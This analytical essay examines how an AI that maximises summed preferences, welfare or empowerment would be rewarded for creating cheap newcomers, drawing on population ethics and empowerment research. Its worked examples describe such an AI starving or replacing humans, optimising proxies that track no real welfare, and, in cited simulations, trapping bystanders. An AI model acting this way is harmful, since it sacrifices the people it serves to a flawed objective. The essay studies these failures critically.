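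In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Christoph Fehige (1998) argues more generally that preferences matter only in that they should not be frustrated, so a satisfied preference is no better than no preference at all. Suppose somebody paints the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Fehige holds that this does Kate no good. On this view, a newcomer with all its wants satisfied would add nothing to the total, and one with some frustrated wants would lower it. An objective that scores only frustration, which a later section tests, would build in this view.

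The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised almost the same objection as Dai, though not about AI, to Peter Singer's preference utilitarianism. Singer had argued that we cannot simply replace self-aware beings, because killing them thwarts their wish to go on living. Hart asked why newly created preferences could not outweigh that wish if other people's preferences can.

Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, replies that satisfying an existing preference is good, but that creating a preference and then satisfying it is a different matter. People don't make themselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. They do walk before a good dinner to work up an appetite, but that is because they already want the extra pleasure. Singer therefore proposes a moral ledger in which each new unsatisfied preference is a debit, cancelled when the preference is satisfied. This would explain why it is wrong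 to have a child who will be miserable, but not obligatory to have one who will be happy. It would also explain why the woman in Parfit's example should wait to conceive, since the child she could have later would probably leave a smaller debit.

Everybody dies with some wishes unsatisfied. Singer accepts that, on the ledger view alone, even the best realistic life therefore comes out slightly negative, so it would have been better if nobody had been born. The blog post *Empty universe* (2011) supports the ledger view with a case about making someone crave marshmallows and then supplying them, but notes that the view also ranks a universe without sentient life above one full of flourishing people. Singer finds it obvious that the flourishing universe is better, though he admits that a preference utilitarian could deny it. To explain why, he adds a second kind of value that does not depend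 on preferences and might include pleasure, love, friendship and knowledge. He concedes that it isn't clear what to do when the two kinds of value conflict.

Leslie Francis, commenting on Singer's chapter, objected that for a utilitarian, large enough credits must be able to outweigh a debit. Singer agreed in his reply (National Humanities Center, 2011). He claimed only that creating one equally good life does not make up for killing a being with preferences about its future. The AI in the ten-person example offers a hundred newcomers for each person. On the ledger, their satisfied preferences add no value, however many newcomers there are. But if their lives also contain pleasure or friendship, those goods can supply the credits. Singer's combined view therefore removes the reward for creating beings that merely want what they have, but keeps it for creating beings whose lives are good in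 other ways.

Jeff McMahan's *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* (2025) argues that the ledger view is untenable. Even without that view, the cases of the addict and of Kate are good evidence that creating a want and then satisfying it is not valuable in itself. They are weaker evidence about creating new beings, because the pill interferes with the life Kate already has, for no reason she would recognise. A new being has no earlier life to interfere with, and may have pleasures and friendships as well as wants. Someone could therefore agree with Fehige about Kate and still think it good to create a happy child.

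### Counting wants or counting what is good for someone

These cases suggest that the mistake is to count wants at all. Suppose a mother wants her estranged son to recover from an illness, and he does, but she never hears of it. An objective that counts satisfied wants would count his recovery once for her and once for him, while one that counts what is good for each of them would probably count it only for him.

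On most accounts of what is good for someone, the being that cares only about the Moon gains nothing from the Moon's orbit, particularly if it has no feelings. The being that is glad to have been born may gain nothing from its birth either. An objective that counts what is good for each being, instead of what each being wants, therefore stops rewarding the AI for creating the beings that are easiest to satisfy. Counting only preferences about one's own life helps much less, because the AI could make beings that want to be in a room at 20 degrees and put them in one.

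The switch has a drawback for existing people. If a woman wins a luxury cruise and asks an AI to spend the money on malaria nets instead, an AI that counts preferences would buy the nets. An AI that counts only what is good for each person might still buy them, because they protect children, but it would give no weight to her request itself. If she asked for the money to be spent on restoring a cathedral that few people will ever visit, this second AI would probably give her the cruise.

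A designer could instead count only some preferences. According to Russell, the economist John Harsanyi proposed ignoring the preferences of people who wish to harm others. A designer could also exclude preferences that are trivial, or that an AI designed to be easy to satisfy. But Harsanyi also held that the only ultimate test of what is good for an individual is that individual's own wants and preferences. Excluding preferences because they are trivial departs from that principle, and a strict enough rule might also exclude a contented man's wish for his bed, his meal and his game of cards.

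Neither approach deals fully with alteration. Alexandra Zinke argues in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that it sometimes seems right to satisfy people by changing what they want instead of changing the facts. But the post *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a pill that makes a happy person abandon her career, her goals and the people she loves, and leaves her with higher lifetime well-being. If higher well-being is all that is good for her, she should take it. The post suggests that taking the pill could be worse for her if she would rather stay true to her attachments. An AI that scored her by her well-being would still have a reason to give it to her.

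An AI that counts what is good for someone can still gain by creating beings. A new being that merely wants a room to be warm may not have a life that is good for it, but one that enjoys the warm room can. If the enjoyment takes few enough resources, the AI still raises the total by taking those resources from the ten people.

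## Welfare: beings whose wellbeing is cheap to produce

Human wellbeing takes a lot of resources to sustain. People need food, medicine and company, and they hardly notice a comfort such as a warm room after a few days. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Bostrom and Shulman argue that digital minds, meaning conscious beings that run on computers, could escape most of these limits. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more wellbeing from the same resources than a human can, and they describe nine routes to making one. Some routes let the same resources support more beings, while others give each being more welfare.

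### More beings from the same resources

Copying is the simplest way to create new beings. Humans need nine months to produce a baby and many more years to produce an adult, but a computer can copy a finished digital mind as soon as there is hardware to run it. Population growth that takes humans centuries might then take a small part of one human lifetime. Copying also speeds up replacement, because the newest version of a digital mind can start on the same machine as soon as someone deletes the old one. An AI whose objective adds up welfare would therefore also replace the beings it had created whenever it found a better design.

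Digital minds may also need less to live on. A virtual house takes less energy and material than a real one, and its occupant never falls ill. Bostrom and Shulman consider a case in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of life instead of one. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, minds with easily satisfied preferences would also need fewer resources to reach the same level of welfare.

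We don't know what size of mind produces the most welfare from a given amount of hardware. If doubling a mind's hardware less than doubles its welfare, an AI gets the highest total by creating enormous numbers of tiny minds. In that case, the world's insects may already have a greater capacity for welfare than humanity. If doubling the hardware more than doubles the welfare, a few giant minds produce the highest total. Bostrom and Shulman think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds turned out to be the most efficient.

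### More welfare in each being

Computer chips run at billions of cycles a second, millions of times faster than neurons fire. A digital mind might therefore think thousands of times faster than a human and fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. Doubling its speed would take about twice the hardware, at least at first. A rich human can't pay to live two years in one, which is partly why extra resources do less and less for people. A digital mind could keep turning extra resources into more life at a nearly constant rate. Hong notes that not everyone agrees more years of experience would mean more welfare.

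Digital minds could also have more frequent and more intense pleasures. A person enjoys eating only until she is full, and boredom weakens most other pleasures, but a designer could leave these limits out. Bostrom and Shulman also give an evolutionary reason to think that stronger pleasures than ours are possible. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose every future chance to reproduce, while no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much. Natural selection therefore favored extreme pains more strongly than extreme pleasures, and a designed mind might have pleasures as intense as the worst human pains. This is speculative, because it explains why evolution might not have produced such pleasures but doesn't show that anyone could build a mind that has them. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin warn that digital minds could also suffer on a vast scale.

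The other routes depend on what welfare is. If it consists of satisfied desires, a digital mind might have stronger desires than any human. If it includes friendship and achievement, a digital mind might keep up more and deeper friendships for far longer, or pursue very complicated projects without losing motivation.

A being that went far enough along these routes would be a utility monster, the kind of being Parfit compared his vast population of drab lives to. Nozick introduced the monster in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) as an objection to utilitarianism, which seems to require sacrificing everyone to the monster. In the ten-person example, suppose there is a being that gains 0.05 points from every unit, however many it already has. Even a starving person's first unit adds less than 0.04, so the AI would give the monster all 1,000 units, raising the total from 8 to 50.

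One being that scores 900 adds as much to a plain sum as a thousand beings that score 0.9 each, but the two cases call for different restraints on the AI. A ban on new beings would prevent copying, but if one of the ten people had moved her mind onto a computer, the AI could still use everyone else's resources to run her faster and faster. A cap on each being's score would prevent that, but not the creation of a great many beings that score below the cap.

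### Hong's chain of replacements

Hong imagines replacing one happy human with ten artificial beings that each have a hundred times the human's welfare, which combines both kinds of route. These "supers", as he calls them, produce a thousand times as much welfare as humans from the same resources. Hong considers a principle he calls Beneficent Replacement, under which a world that includes a happy human would be better with ten supers in that human's place and everything else unchanged.

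Suppose a hundred humans have all the universe's resources. Under Beneficent Replacement, replacing one of them with ten supers makes the population better, and so does each further replacement. After a hundred replacements, there are a thousand supers and no humans. Because "better than" is transitive, this last population must be better than all the earlier ones. Anyone who thinks a mixture of humans and supers would be best must therefore reject Beneficent Replacement.

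Hong finds that most of the standard theories accept it:

| View | Does each replacement make the world better? |
|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Yes, because total welfare rises |
| Average utilitarianism | Yes, because average welfare rises |
| Prioritarianism, which gives more weight to gains for the worse off | Yes, though by less than the rise in total welfare |
| Critical-level utilitarianism, which counts a life as a gain only above a set level | Yes, unless that level is far above the supers' welfare |
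| Weak person-affecting views, which give benefits to particular people special weight | It can, because other considerations also count |
| Strong person-affecting views, which require an improvement to be better for someone | No, but it doesn't make the world worse either |

In the ten-person example, a super would need 10 units and score 80. Replacing the first person with ten supers would raise the total from 8 to 807.2 and the average from 0.8 to about 42.5. If a prioritarian added up the square roots of the scores instead, the ten supers would still count for a hundred times as much as the person they replaced. Even if welfare above the highest human level counted for nothing, they would count for at least ten times as much because there are ten of them. Hong thinks replacing humanity would be wrong, and he proposes giving extra weight to worse-off groups as well as worse-off individuals.

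The argument compares populations and leaves out how one replaces the other. Somebody might kill the humans, or they might die of old age and supers might take the place of the children they would have had. Hong allows that people may have moral reasons not to replace humanity even if the result would be better, and that things other than welfare may be valuable. He sets both possibilities aside to ask whether someone who cares only about welfare and consequences can still defend humanity. An AI that maximises summed welfare would likewise take only welfare and consequences into account.

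### Whether replacement would be a loss

Some total utilitarians accept Hong's conclusion and see nothing wrong with it. If welfare matters equally no matter who has it, a universe full of happy digital minds would be a great success. Bostrom and Shulman note that people who value creating good lives could regard failing to create such beings as an existential catastrophe, because the future would lose most of its potential value.

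Defenders of this position point out that nearly everyone now alive will die within a century anyway and leave the world to others, whose values may be very different. They also distinguish replacement by AIs from ordinary extinction, because an asteroid could leave a planet with nobody on it, while a civilisation of AIs might be full of beings who enjoy their lives. On this view, preferring humans just because they are human is a prejudice. Someone can hold this view and still think that killing everyone would be terrible for the people killed.

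These utilitarians also doubt that humans would use the universe's resources to produce much welfare. Few people are total utilitarians, most want to preserve wilderness, and many would rather live in a small, rich population than a huge, poorer one. AIs might not share those preferences and could support far more happy beings.

Other utilitarians disagree. They expect deliberately designed minds to have far more welfare per unit of resources than minds that an AI happens to create while pursuing something else, so the most important factor is whether those in charge want to create good lives. Some humans do, perhaps because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy for others, while an AI might have neither these feelings nor empathy. Keeping humans in charge also leaves open the option of handing resources to digital minds later, but this is an advantage only if the humans who decide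 would choose well.

Much of this debate concerns AIs that have acquired goals of their own. An AI built to maximise summed welfare would be trying to create good lives, so the objection about accidental welfare wouldn't apply. If it measured welfare accurately, a total utilitarian would have little reason to object to its actions.

Suppose everyone agrees that the thousand newcomers in the ten-person example are conscious and happy. Total utilitarians think the newcomers' happiness makes up for the deaths of the original ten people, while their opponents think it can't, because none of it goes to the people who died. More research on computers or brains would not settle that disagreement. But if the newcomers feel nothing, a utilitarian who cares about happiness has as much reason as anyone to regret the replacement.

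People who reject total utilitarianism could still face similar demands once digital minds exist. Suppose a government pays everyone, including digital minds, an equal basic income. As digital minds multiply, the payment could fall below what a human needs to survive but still cover a digital mind's electricity. If the government tried to produce equal benefits instead, most of the money would go to digital minds, because a sum that keeps a human alive for a day might run a digital mind for a year. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has used a related argument against creating "posthumans", whose claims on resources could outweigh ours.

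Bostrom and Shulman propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. They estimate that this may be at least 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world much richer. By total utilitarian standards, it is about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything, but an AI that maximised only total welfare would still take the last 0.01% from humans.

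### Whether AI systems have any welfare

Hong stipulates that the supers in his argument have welfare, but nobody knows whether any real AI systems do. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophy paper, argues that some already do if leading theories of wellbeing and of mental states are correct. It focuses on "language agents", language models with added abilities to observe, remember and plan. But many philosophers think that nothing can be good or bad for a being without conscious experiences.

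Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle. The experts put the chance that such systems will exist by 2030 at 20%, and by 2100 at 65%. These figures could be too high, because researchers who choose to study digital minds may be more inclined to think such minds are possible.

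Some prominent writers are much more certain, in both directions. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, flatly denies that AIs experience anything, and argues that training them to think they might would make them harder to control. Berg (2025), in *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today*, holds that nobody can reasonably dismiss the possibility any longer. The philosopher Tim Crane objects that simulating a mind is different from making one. In *Could 'real existing AI' be sentient?*, Crane (2026) argues that people who say AI could be sentient because minds are a kind of computation are assuming what they need to prove.

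In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) tried to weigh the evidence on AI consciousness without picking a single theory. They combined thirteen perspectives on consciousness with 206 indicators, ranging from whether a system is made of carbon to how well it solves visual puzzles. Overall, the evidence was against language models from 2024 being conscious, but it was much weaker than the evidence against ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Under some of the perspectives, the evidence favoured the language models being conscious. Today's models are much more capable, so the result may not hold for them.

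On a hedonist view, a conscious AI would have welfare only if some of its experiences felt good or bad. Researchers call this quality "valence", and *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) suggests studying it because it may be easier to investigate than consciousness. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, reviews three studies that found something like valence in language models. The models had internal states that could be positive or negative, varied in strength and responded systematically to events. But preferences, judgements about value or role-play could explain these findings just as well. In a study by Anthropic researchers, a model used the same internal representations for the emotions of the AI assistant, the user and characters in stories, which a system could do without feeling any emotion itself.

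Doubt about the newcomers' welfare does not remove the incentive to create them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that every newcomer in the ten-person example has a welfare of 0.9, and a 99% chance that none has any. An AI that maximises the expected total, which weights each possible total by its probability, counts each newcomer as having a welfare of 0.009. Its best plan leaves each of the ten people with about 28 units and uses the other 720 or so on beings that almost certainly have no welfare. If the chance that the newcomers have welfare is above about 4.4%, the people get nothing. Making more newcomers doesn't spread the risk, because they all have the same design.

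The precautions developers have taken so far require far fewer resources. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic published a welfare assessment with its Opus 4 model and lets some models end persistently abusive conversations. If the models have no welfare, very little has been lost. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports that the neuroscientist Anil Seth worries that people who wrongly think AI is conscious will waste precious resources on its welfare. An AI maximising expected welfare could waste nearly all of humanity's resources in this way.

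### When the AI maximises the wrong measurement

An AI can't observe welfare directly, so it has to rely on signs such as what a being says, what it chooses or what happens inside it. Because a being can show these signs without having welfare, an AI trying to maximize welfare could fill the world with beings that score highly but have no welfare. Preference satisfaction avoids part of this problem because it doesn't require feelings.

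*AI Wellbeing*, a 2026 experimental study by the Center for AI Safety that shares its title with the philosophy paper, shows how strange the highest-scoring things might be. The researchers asked language models to choose between experiences, calculated a score from the choices, and then searched for inputs that maximised it. Some of the resulting images look like random noise to humans. In contrived tests, models chose one of the optimised texts over saving a human life.

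The researchers trained the optimised inputs using only the models' choices, but the inputs also made the models report more happiness and respond more positively. The Center for AI Safety treats this as evidence that the measurements track the same underlying thing. That thing might be welfare or a learned pattern of how a happy character would talk and choose. The Center says that current AIs are not necessarily conscious.

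Training can change the signs of welfare too. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), researchers repeatedly rejected answers from the model Gemma 3 27B, which then showed more signs of frustration and became more likely to break rules. Further training on its own narrated solutions reduced these signs of frustration. An AI that judged welfare by such signs could raise the total with this kind of training, whether or not any model felt better.

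Even a fairly accurate test might not be good enough. Suppose an AI tests a hundred designs for newcomers and scores ninety-nine correctly. The best of those needs 1 unit of resources and scores 0.9. The hundredth also scores 0.9 but needs only 0.1 units and feels nothing. The AI would use its 1,000 units to make 10,000 copies of the hundredth design, for a measured total of 9,000 and an actual total of 0. This kind of mistake is especially likely because the AI is looking for designs that need few resources, and leaving out whatever produces feelings may be a good way to save resources.

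Designers could let the AI create only beings that closely resemble humans, such as detailed simulations of human brains. Their welfare would be easier to believe in, though Crane's objection to simulations would still apply. They would also probably need more resources than simpler designs. Without such a restriction, the AI might choose a design that suffers. If each of the 10,000 copies had a welfare of −0.9 but had learned to report being happy, the measured total would still be 9,000, while the actual total would be −9,000.

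## Empowerment: beings whose control is cheap to raise

An AI that adds up empowerment needs only facts about what each being could bring about. It can work these out from a model of the world, without information about what anyone wants or feels. Such facts are easier to check than happiness, which nobody can observe directly. For example, anyone can test whether a lever opens a door by pulling it.

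### Control measured in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, were looking for one quantity that a bacterium gains by finding sugar, a chimpanzee by rising in status and a person by earning money. They proposed that all three gain more ways to influence what happens next. To measure this influence, they used channel capacity, an idea from information theory. A channel carries a signal from a sender to a receiver, as a telephone line does, and its capacity is the most information that the received signal can contain about the sent one. Klyubin and colleagues treat a being's actions as the sent signal and what it later senses as the received one. Its empowerment is then

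$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S)$$

Here $A$ is the sequence of actions the being takes over a fixed number of steps, and $S$ is what it senses at the end. The mutual information $I(A;S)$ is the average number of bits that $S$ reveals about $A$. Empowerment is the largest value of $I(A;S)$ over all probability distributions $p(a)$ on action sequences, so it measures how much influence a being could have, regardless of how it actually behaves. Later researchers often use $S$ for the state of the world instead.

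Suppose a woman stands in a hall with four doors to four different rooms, and she always reaches the room she picks. If she picks at random, anyone who finds her in a room learns which door she chose. That is 2 bits of information, as much as the answers to two yes-or-no questions can give. No other way of choosing would reveal more, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If a guard decided which room she entered, her empowerment would be 0 bits. In general, a being that can reliably choose among $k$ outcomes has $\log_2 k$ bits of empowerment, which is 1 bit for two outcomes, 3 for eight and about 10 for a thousand.

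Unreliable control gives fewer bits. If she has two buttons, and each does what she intends nine times in ten and the opposite otherwise, she has about 0.53 bits instead of 1. Control counts whether or not it is useful. Klyubin and colleagues consider an agent in total darkness, where eyes add nothing to its empowerment. If the agent can produce a flash that its eyes detect, the eyes and the flash both add to its empowerment, even if the flash serves no purpose.

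A being's empowerment is also limited by how many different sequences of actions it can take in the time allowed. Somebody who can press one of two buttons each second has 1,024 possible sequences over ten seconds, so at most 10 bits of empowerment, no matter how much machinery the buttons control. A digital mind that acted a thousand times as fast could have up to 10,000 bits over the same ten seconds.

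### An aim for robots and AI assistants

Klyubin and colleagues described empowerment as something a being might seek for itself. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, applied the idea to robots that work with people. Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws tell robots to protect humans, obey them and preserve themselves. Salge and Polani doubt that robots understand words like "harm" well enough to follow such laws, and suggest that empowerment could produce similar behaviour without relying on words. A robot that keeps its human partner's empowerment high has a reason to keep that person alive and uninjured, since an injury removes options and death removes all of them. They offer this as a heuristic for a robot with another main task, not as a complete ethics for robots.

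Tim Franzmeyer, Mateusz Malinowski and João Henriques later built simulated assistants that enlarge another agent's choices without knowing what it wants. They measured those choices roughly by how many states the agent can reach. In one small grid world, an assistant opened a door for the other agent. If the assistant planned far enough ahead, it also moved out of the way so that the agent could reach a reward at the end of a tunnel. An assistant that planned only a few steps ahead blocked the tunnel, because an agent in a tunnel has few places to go.

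Jacob Cannell's forum post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* describes these experiments and proposes empowerment as an aim for AI systems far more capable than people. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more knowledge, wealth, health and influence, so Cannell concludes that a safe AI can empower people without learning their values in detail.

Several readers objected that people want to use their power, and using it often means giving some of it up. One cited an experiment in which an AI copilot helped people land a simulated spacecraft. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot kept the craft hovering, since landing would have left the pilot with fewer options. Cannell replied that the simulation was too short to show the long-term benefits of landing. But he agreed that empowerment leaves out short-term pleasures, such as an expensive meal,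 which is why his title includes "almost".

Cannell's post leaves open whose empowerment should count. He considers humanity, animals, aliens and even fictional beings, and answers "Maybe yes", depending on how broadly the AI recognises agents. The choice could affect how many people there are. Cannell thinks an AI that served only a few particular humans might try to end reproduction, and that one serving humans in general might want them to move their minds onto computers and reduce the biological population.

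Cannell also leaves open how to combine the empowerment of many agents, and says this may require something like a theory of government. Another possibility, raised in the comments, is to treat everyone as a single coordinated agent. A comment on *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”*, a reply to Cannell's post, suggests empowering every agent in the world, giving more weight to those that show more evidence of being agents.

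### Why adding up bits favours many weak beings

Adding the scores is the simplest way to combine them, and it gives the AI a strong incentive to create new beings. Suppose each option takes one unit of resources and the AI has 1,000 units. If it gives one being all 1,000 options, the total is about 10 bits. If it gives 500 beings two options each, every being has 1 bit and the total is 500 bits.

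| How the AI divides the 1,000 units | Total bits | Total number of options |
|---|---|---|
| One being with 1,000 options | 10 | 1,000 |
| Ten beings with 100 options each | 66 | 1,000 |
| 333 beings with 3 options each | 528 | 999 |
| 500 beings with 2 options each | 500 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 beings with 1 option each | 0 | 1,000 |

The difference comes from the logarithm. A being's second option adds one bit, its hundredth about 0.014 bits and its thousandth about 0.0014, so the AI gains far more by giving a few options to a new being than by giving them to one that already has many. The best number is three options per being. A being with only one option scores zero because it has nothing to choose between.

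In the ten-person example, suppose each unit gives a person one option. With 100 units each, the ten people each have about 6.6 bits. If newcomers can also turn each unit into an option, the best plan creates 323 newcomers and leaves everyone, including the ten people, with three options. The ten people keep three because losing an option removes more bits when fewer options remain.

This protection fails if people need anything besides options. Suppose a person needs 10 units of food before she can do anything. Keeping her alive with three options then takes 13 units and adds 1.6 bits, but the same units would support four newcomers with a total of 6.3 bits. Giving her more options would not change this, so the AI would let her starve.

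Adding newcomers can raise the total even when they need far more than people do. If each newcomer needs 100 units before it has any options, and people need none, the total is highest with four newcomers. Everyone then has about 43 options, so each of the ten people has lost more than half of theirs.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring empowerment per joule of energy, much as Shulman did for pleasure. An AI that added up bits of empowerment would look for the beings with the most empowerment per joule. It would have little reason to make a utility monster, because each extra bit requires doubling a being's options.

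The designers could add up the number of options instead of the bits. The total is then 1,000 however the AI divides the units, so creating more beings doesn't raise it, and creating a newcomer lowers it if the newcomer needs even one unit before it has any options. The incentive returns if newcomers need fewer units per option than people do. A newcomer that needs only half a unit per option would get all the units, for a total of 2,000, because without the logarithm a person's last options count no more than any others. This count also gives a powerless being a score of 1, since one outcome is still possible for it.

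The results also depend on how resources turn into options. In the table, each unit adds one item to a menu from which a being picks a single item. If each unit instead added a switch that a being could turn on or off independently, a being with $n$ switches could produce $2^n$ combinations and would have $n$ bits. A thousand switches would then give 1,000 bits in total, whether one being had them all or 500 beings had two each. If we counted combinations instead of bits, the total would be far higher with one being holding every switch ($2^{1000}$) than with 500 beings holding two each (2,000).

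Heitzig and Potham suggest that power might grow in proportion to money if people can pay others to make independent choices on their behalf. An AI that adds up bits would then gain nothing just by dividing the money among more people. But people who have to work the switches themselves eventually run out of time. Once the ten people can't use any more switches, the AI can increase the total only by making them faster or by creating beings that can use the remaining switches.

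The argument that summing empowerment rewards creating new beings rests on this arithmetic, not on any experiment. Cannell and the commenters don't make the argument, and the assistants Cannell describes could not create other agents. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) trained a simulated robot to increase one person's power, with the number of people fixed at one. In all five runs, the robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the person's way. They briefly warn of problems with population ethics but don't say what those problems would be.

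### Control without wants or feelings

A being can have empowerment without wants or feelings. Klyubin and colleagues say that the concept applies to "any sensorimotor apparatus", meaning anything that can act and sense. A circuit that can switch a lamp on or off and detect the light has 1 bit of empowerment, the same as a person who can choose between two rooms. Cannell notes that one could even calculate empowerment for an output that no agent controls.

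The circuit doesn't have to use the switch. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) explains that the formula uses the best way of choosing actions only to calculate the score, not to predict what anyone will do. A newcomer could therefore get the full score for options it never uses. The AI might even prefer such newcomers to people, who use up options by marrying, spending their savings or landing their spacecraft.

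A chip that writes to its own memory and reads back the result could need even fewer resources. With 20 memory cells, it could produce about a million different patterns, which gives it 20 bits of empowerment. Cannell discusses a similar loophole, in which an agent gets a high score from a mirror or from a command that repeats whatever the agent types. Cannell proposes measuring the agent's effect on the state of the world instead of on what it senses. This would not exclude the chip, because its memory is part of the world.

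Ignorance doesn't lower the score either, at least in the original definition. Cannell points out that anyone could gain control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency by typing the right sequence of characters. The formula counts this as something they could do, although nobody could find the sequence. A newcomer with a keyboard and an internet connection would get the same credit without knowing what money is. Cannell thinks a practical version would have to consider what an agent could realistically work out. Newcomers would then need some ability to plan, and would probably take more resources to build.

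Designers could also count only agents. Cannell mentions a definition of an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects, but a fairly simple program could meet it. Giving more weight to things that show more evidence of agency would lower a lamp circuit's score, but it would reward the AI for building simple devices that look like agents.

Unlike the other two scores, empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues define it can't fall below zero, which is the score of a being that controls nothing. A being in constant pain therefore adds 1 bit if it has a working switch. Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power can be negative when a person's outcomes are random and nothing the person does affects them, but it doesn't count pain itself.

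### Two people and one door

One person's control can reduce another's, which limits how much the AI gains by adding beings to a shared world. Suppose Ann can set a door to open or closed, which gives her 1 bit of empowerment. The AI creates Ben with the same controls. Each makes one choice, in an order neither can predict, and the later choice decides the door's position. If Ben chooses at random, Ann decides the position half the time, and Ben makes the same choice as her in half of the remaining cases. The door therefore ends up as she wanted three times in four, which leaves her with about 0.19 bits. If Ann also chooses at random, Ben has about 0.19 bits too, so creating him has lowered the total from 1 bit to about 0.38.

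The loss is this large because neither can predict what the other will do. If they agreed to use the door on alternate days, each would have 1 bit half the time, and the total would average 1 bit. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports a related result from simulations with several agents. An agent's empowerment falls when it interacts with another agent whose behaviour is hard to predict, so agents that maximise their own empowerment avoid one another.

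Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured crowding in small simulated worlds containing a user, a bystander and an assistant. The assistant learned to increase the user's empowerment, mostly by moving boxes. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, it reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of the randomly generated layouts, depending on which actions it could take. In some layouts it left the bystander trapped in a corner behind a box, because freeing the bystander would not have increased the user's empowerment.

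In a smaller trial, Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, although the user reached fewer goals. Adding up the scores of a fixed group can therefore protect people whom the assistant would otherwise ignore. Nobody in these worlds could be replaced, because the assistant had no way to create another agent.

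An AI that could design new beings could avoid most crowding by giving each one something separate to control. For example, a thousand chips that each control only their own memory don't interfere with one another. Crowding would then protect people only if they were already using something the new beings needed.

The AI could also avoid crowding by creating beings that never act. Suppose Ann and a thousand newcomers each have a button that switches the door between open and closed. If nobody presses a button, each of them could still decide the door's position by pressing theirs, so each has 1 bit, for a total of 1,001 bits from a single door. If Ann starts pressing her button at random, none of the newcomers can predict where the door will end up, and their scores fall to zero. The AI could then gain 1,000 bits by persuading her to leave the button alone. Her own score would stay at 1 bit,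 because it measures what she could do, whether or not she does it.

Yang and colleagues use a version called effective empowerment, which measures the influence agents have through the actions they actually take. Beings that never press their buttons score zero, so the AI would no longer gain by creating them. It would instead gain by creating beings that constantly do different things in their own compartments, even at random.

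Cannell's suggestion of treating everyone as one coordinated agent would remove the double counting. Ann and the thousand newcomers can together put the door in only two positions, so the group has 1 bit however many members it has. The AI would gain nothing by adding people who can only do what the group can already do. But 500 beings that each control a separate switch would have 500 bits together, so newcomers who can do something the group couldn't do before would still raise the total. The AI would also have no reason to share control fairly, because the group's score would be the same if one person controlled all 500 switches and had time to use them.

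## Changing what a newcomer adds to the total

Whichever of the three scores an AI adds up across beings, it gains by creating a being that needs few resources and scores above zero. That gain depends on where zero is, so a designer could move the zero point. If the objective subtracts a fixed amount from every being's score, a newcomer raises the total only if it scores more than that amount.

### Critical levels

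Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *Population ethics with thresholds*, credit the economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson with the best-known rule of this kind, critical-level utilitarianism, which dates from 1984. It subtracts a fixed *critical level*, $c$, from everyone's score:

$$V_c(w) = \sum_{i \in E(w)} (s_i(w) - c)$$

A new being that scores exactly $c$ leaves the total unchanged, and one that scores less lowers it, even if its life is worth living. If $c$ is zero, the rule reduces to the plain sum.

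The rule's main attraction is that it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. If $c$ is above zero, an enormous population of lives barely worth living lowers the total, and a larger one lowers it further. But the rule also implies that adding someone with a life worth living can make the world worse, even if it affects nobody else. In *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005) accept this implication, arguing that people who don't exist have no interests, so nobody loses anything by not being created.

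Critical levels work well for ordinary people. Suppose $c$ is 0.65 in the ten-person example and the AI can't make specially designed beings. An eleventh person would raise the plain total by 0.63, from 8 to 8.63. The rule subtracts 0.65 for her, so the AI leaves the population at ten. Each of the ten scores 0.8 and so still adds 0.15 after the subtraction.

Blackorby and colleagues also prove that the only rules that meet six conditions are critical-level rules with $c$ above zero, including versions that first rescale the scores, for example to favour the worse off. Most of the conditions are mild. One, for example, is that it must not matter which person has which score. The most demanding condition is that beings who exist and score the same under two options must not affect which option is better. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*,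 defend it with the example of humans who leave Earth on a spaceship, settle a distant planet and lose all contact with home. When the settlers make a decision, they shouldn't need to know how many people live on Earth or how well they are doing. An earlier paper, *Intertemporal Population Ethics* by Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), relies on a similar condition about the dead. The condition requires $c$ to be the same for every population, because if adding someone at a certain score makes no difference in one population, it must make no difference in any other.

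### Critical levels and designed newcomers

Suppose again that the AI can make newcomers that need 1 unit and score 0.9. If $c$ is 0.5, each newcomer still adds 0.4, about ten times what a starving person gains from her first unit, so the AI spends everything on newcomers. If $c$ is 0.95, each newcomer lowers the total by 0.05, so the AI makes none, but each of the ten people also lowers the total, by 0.15.

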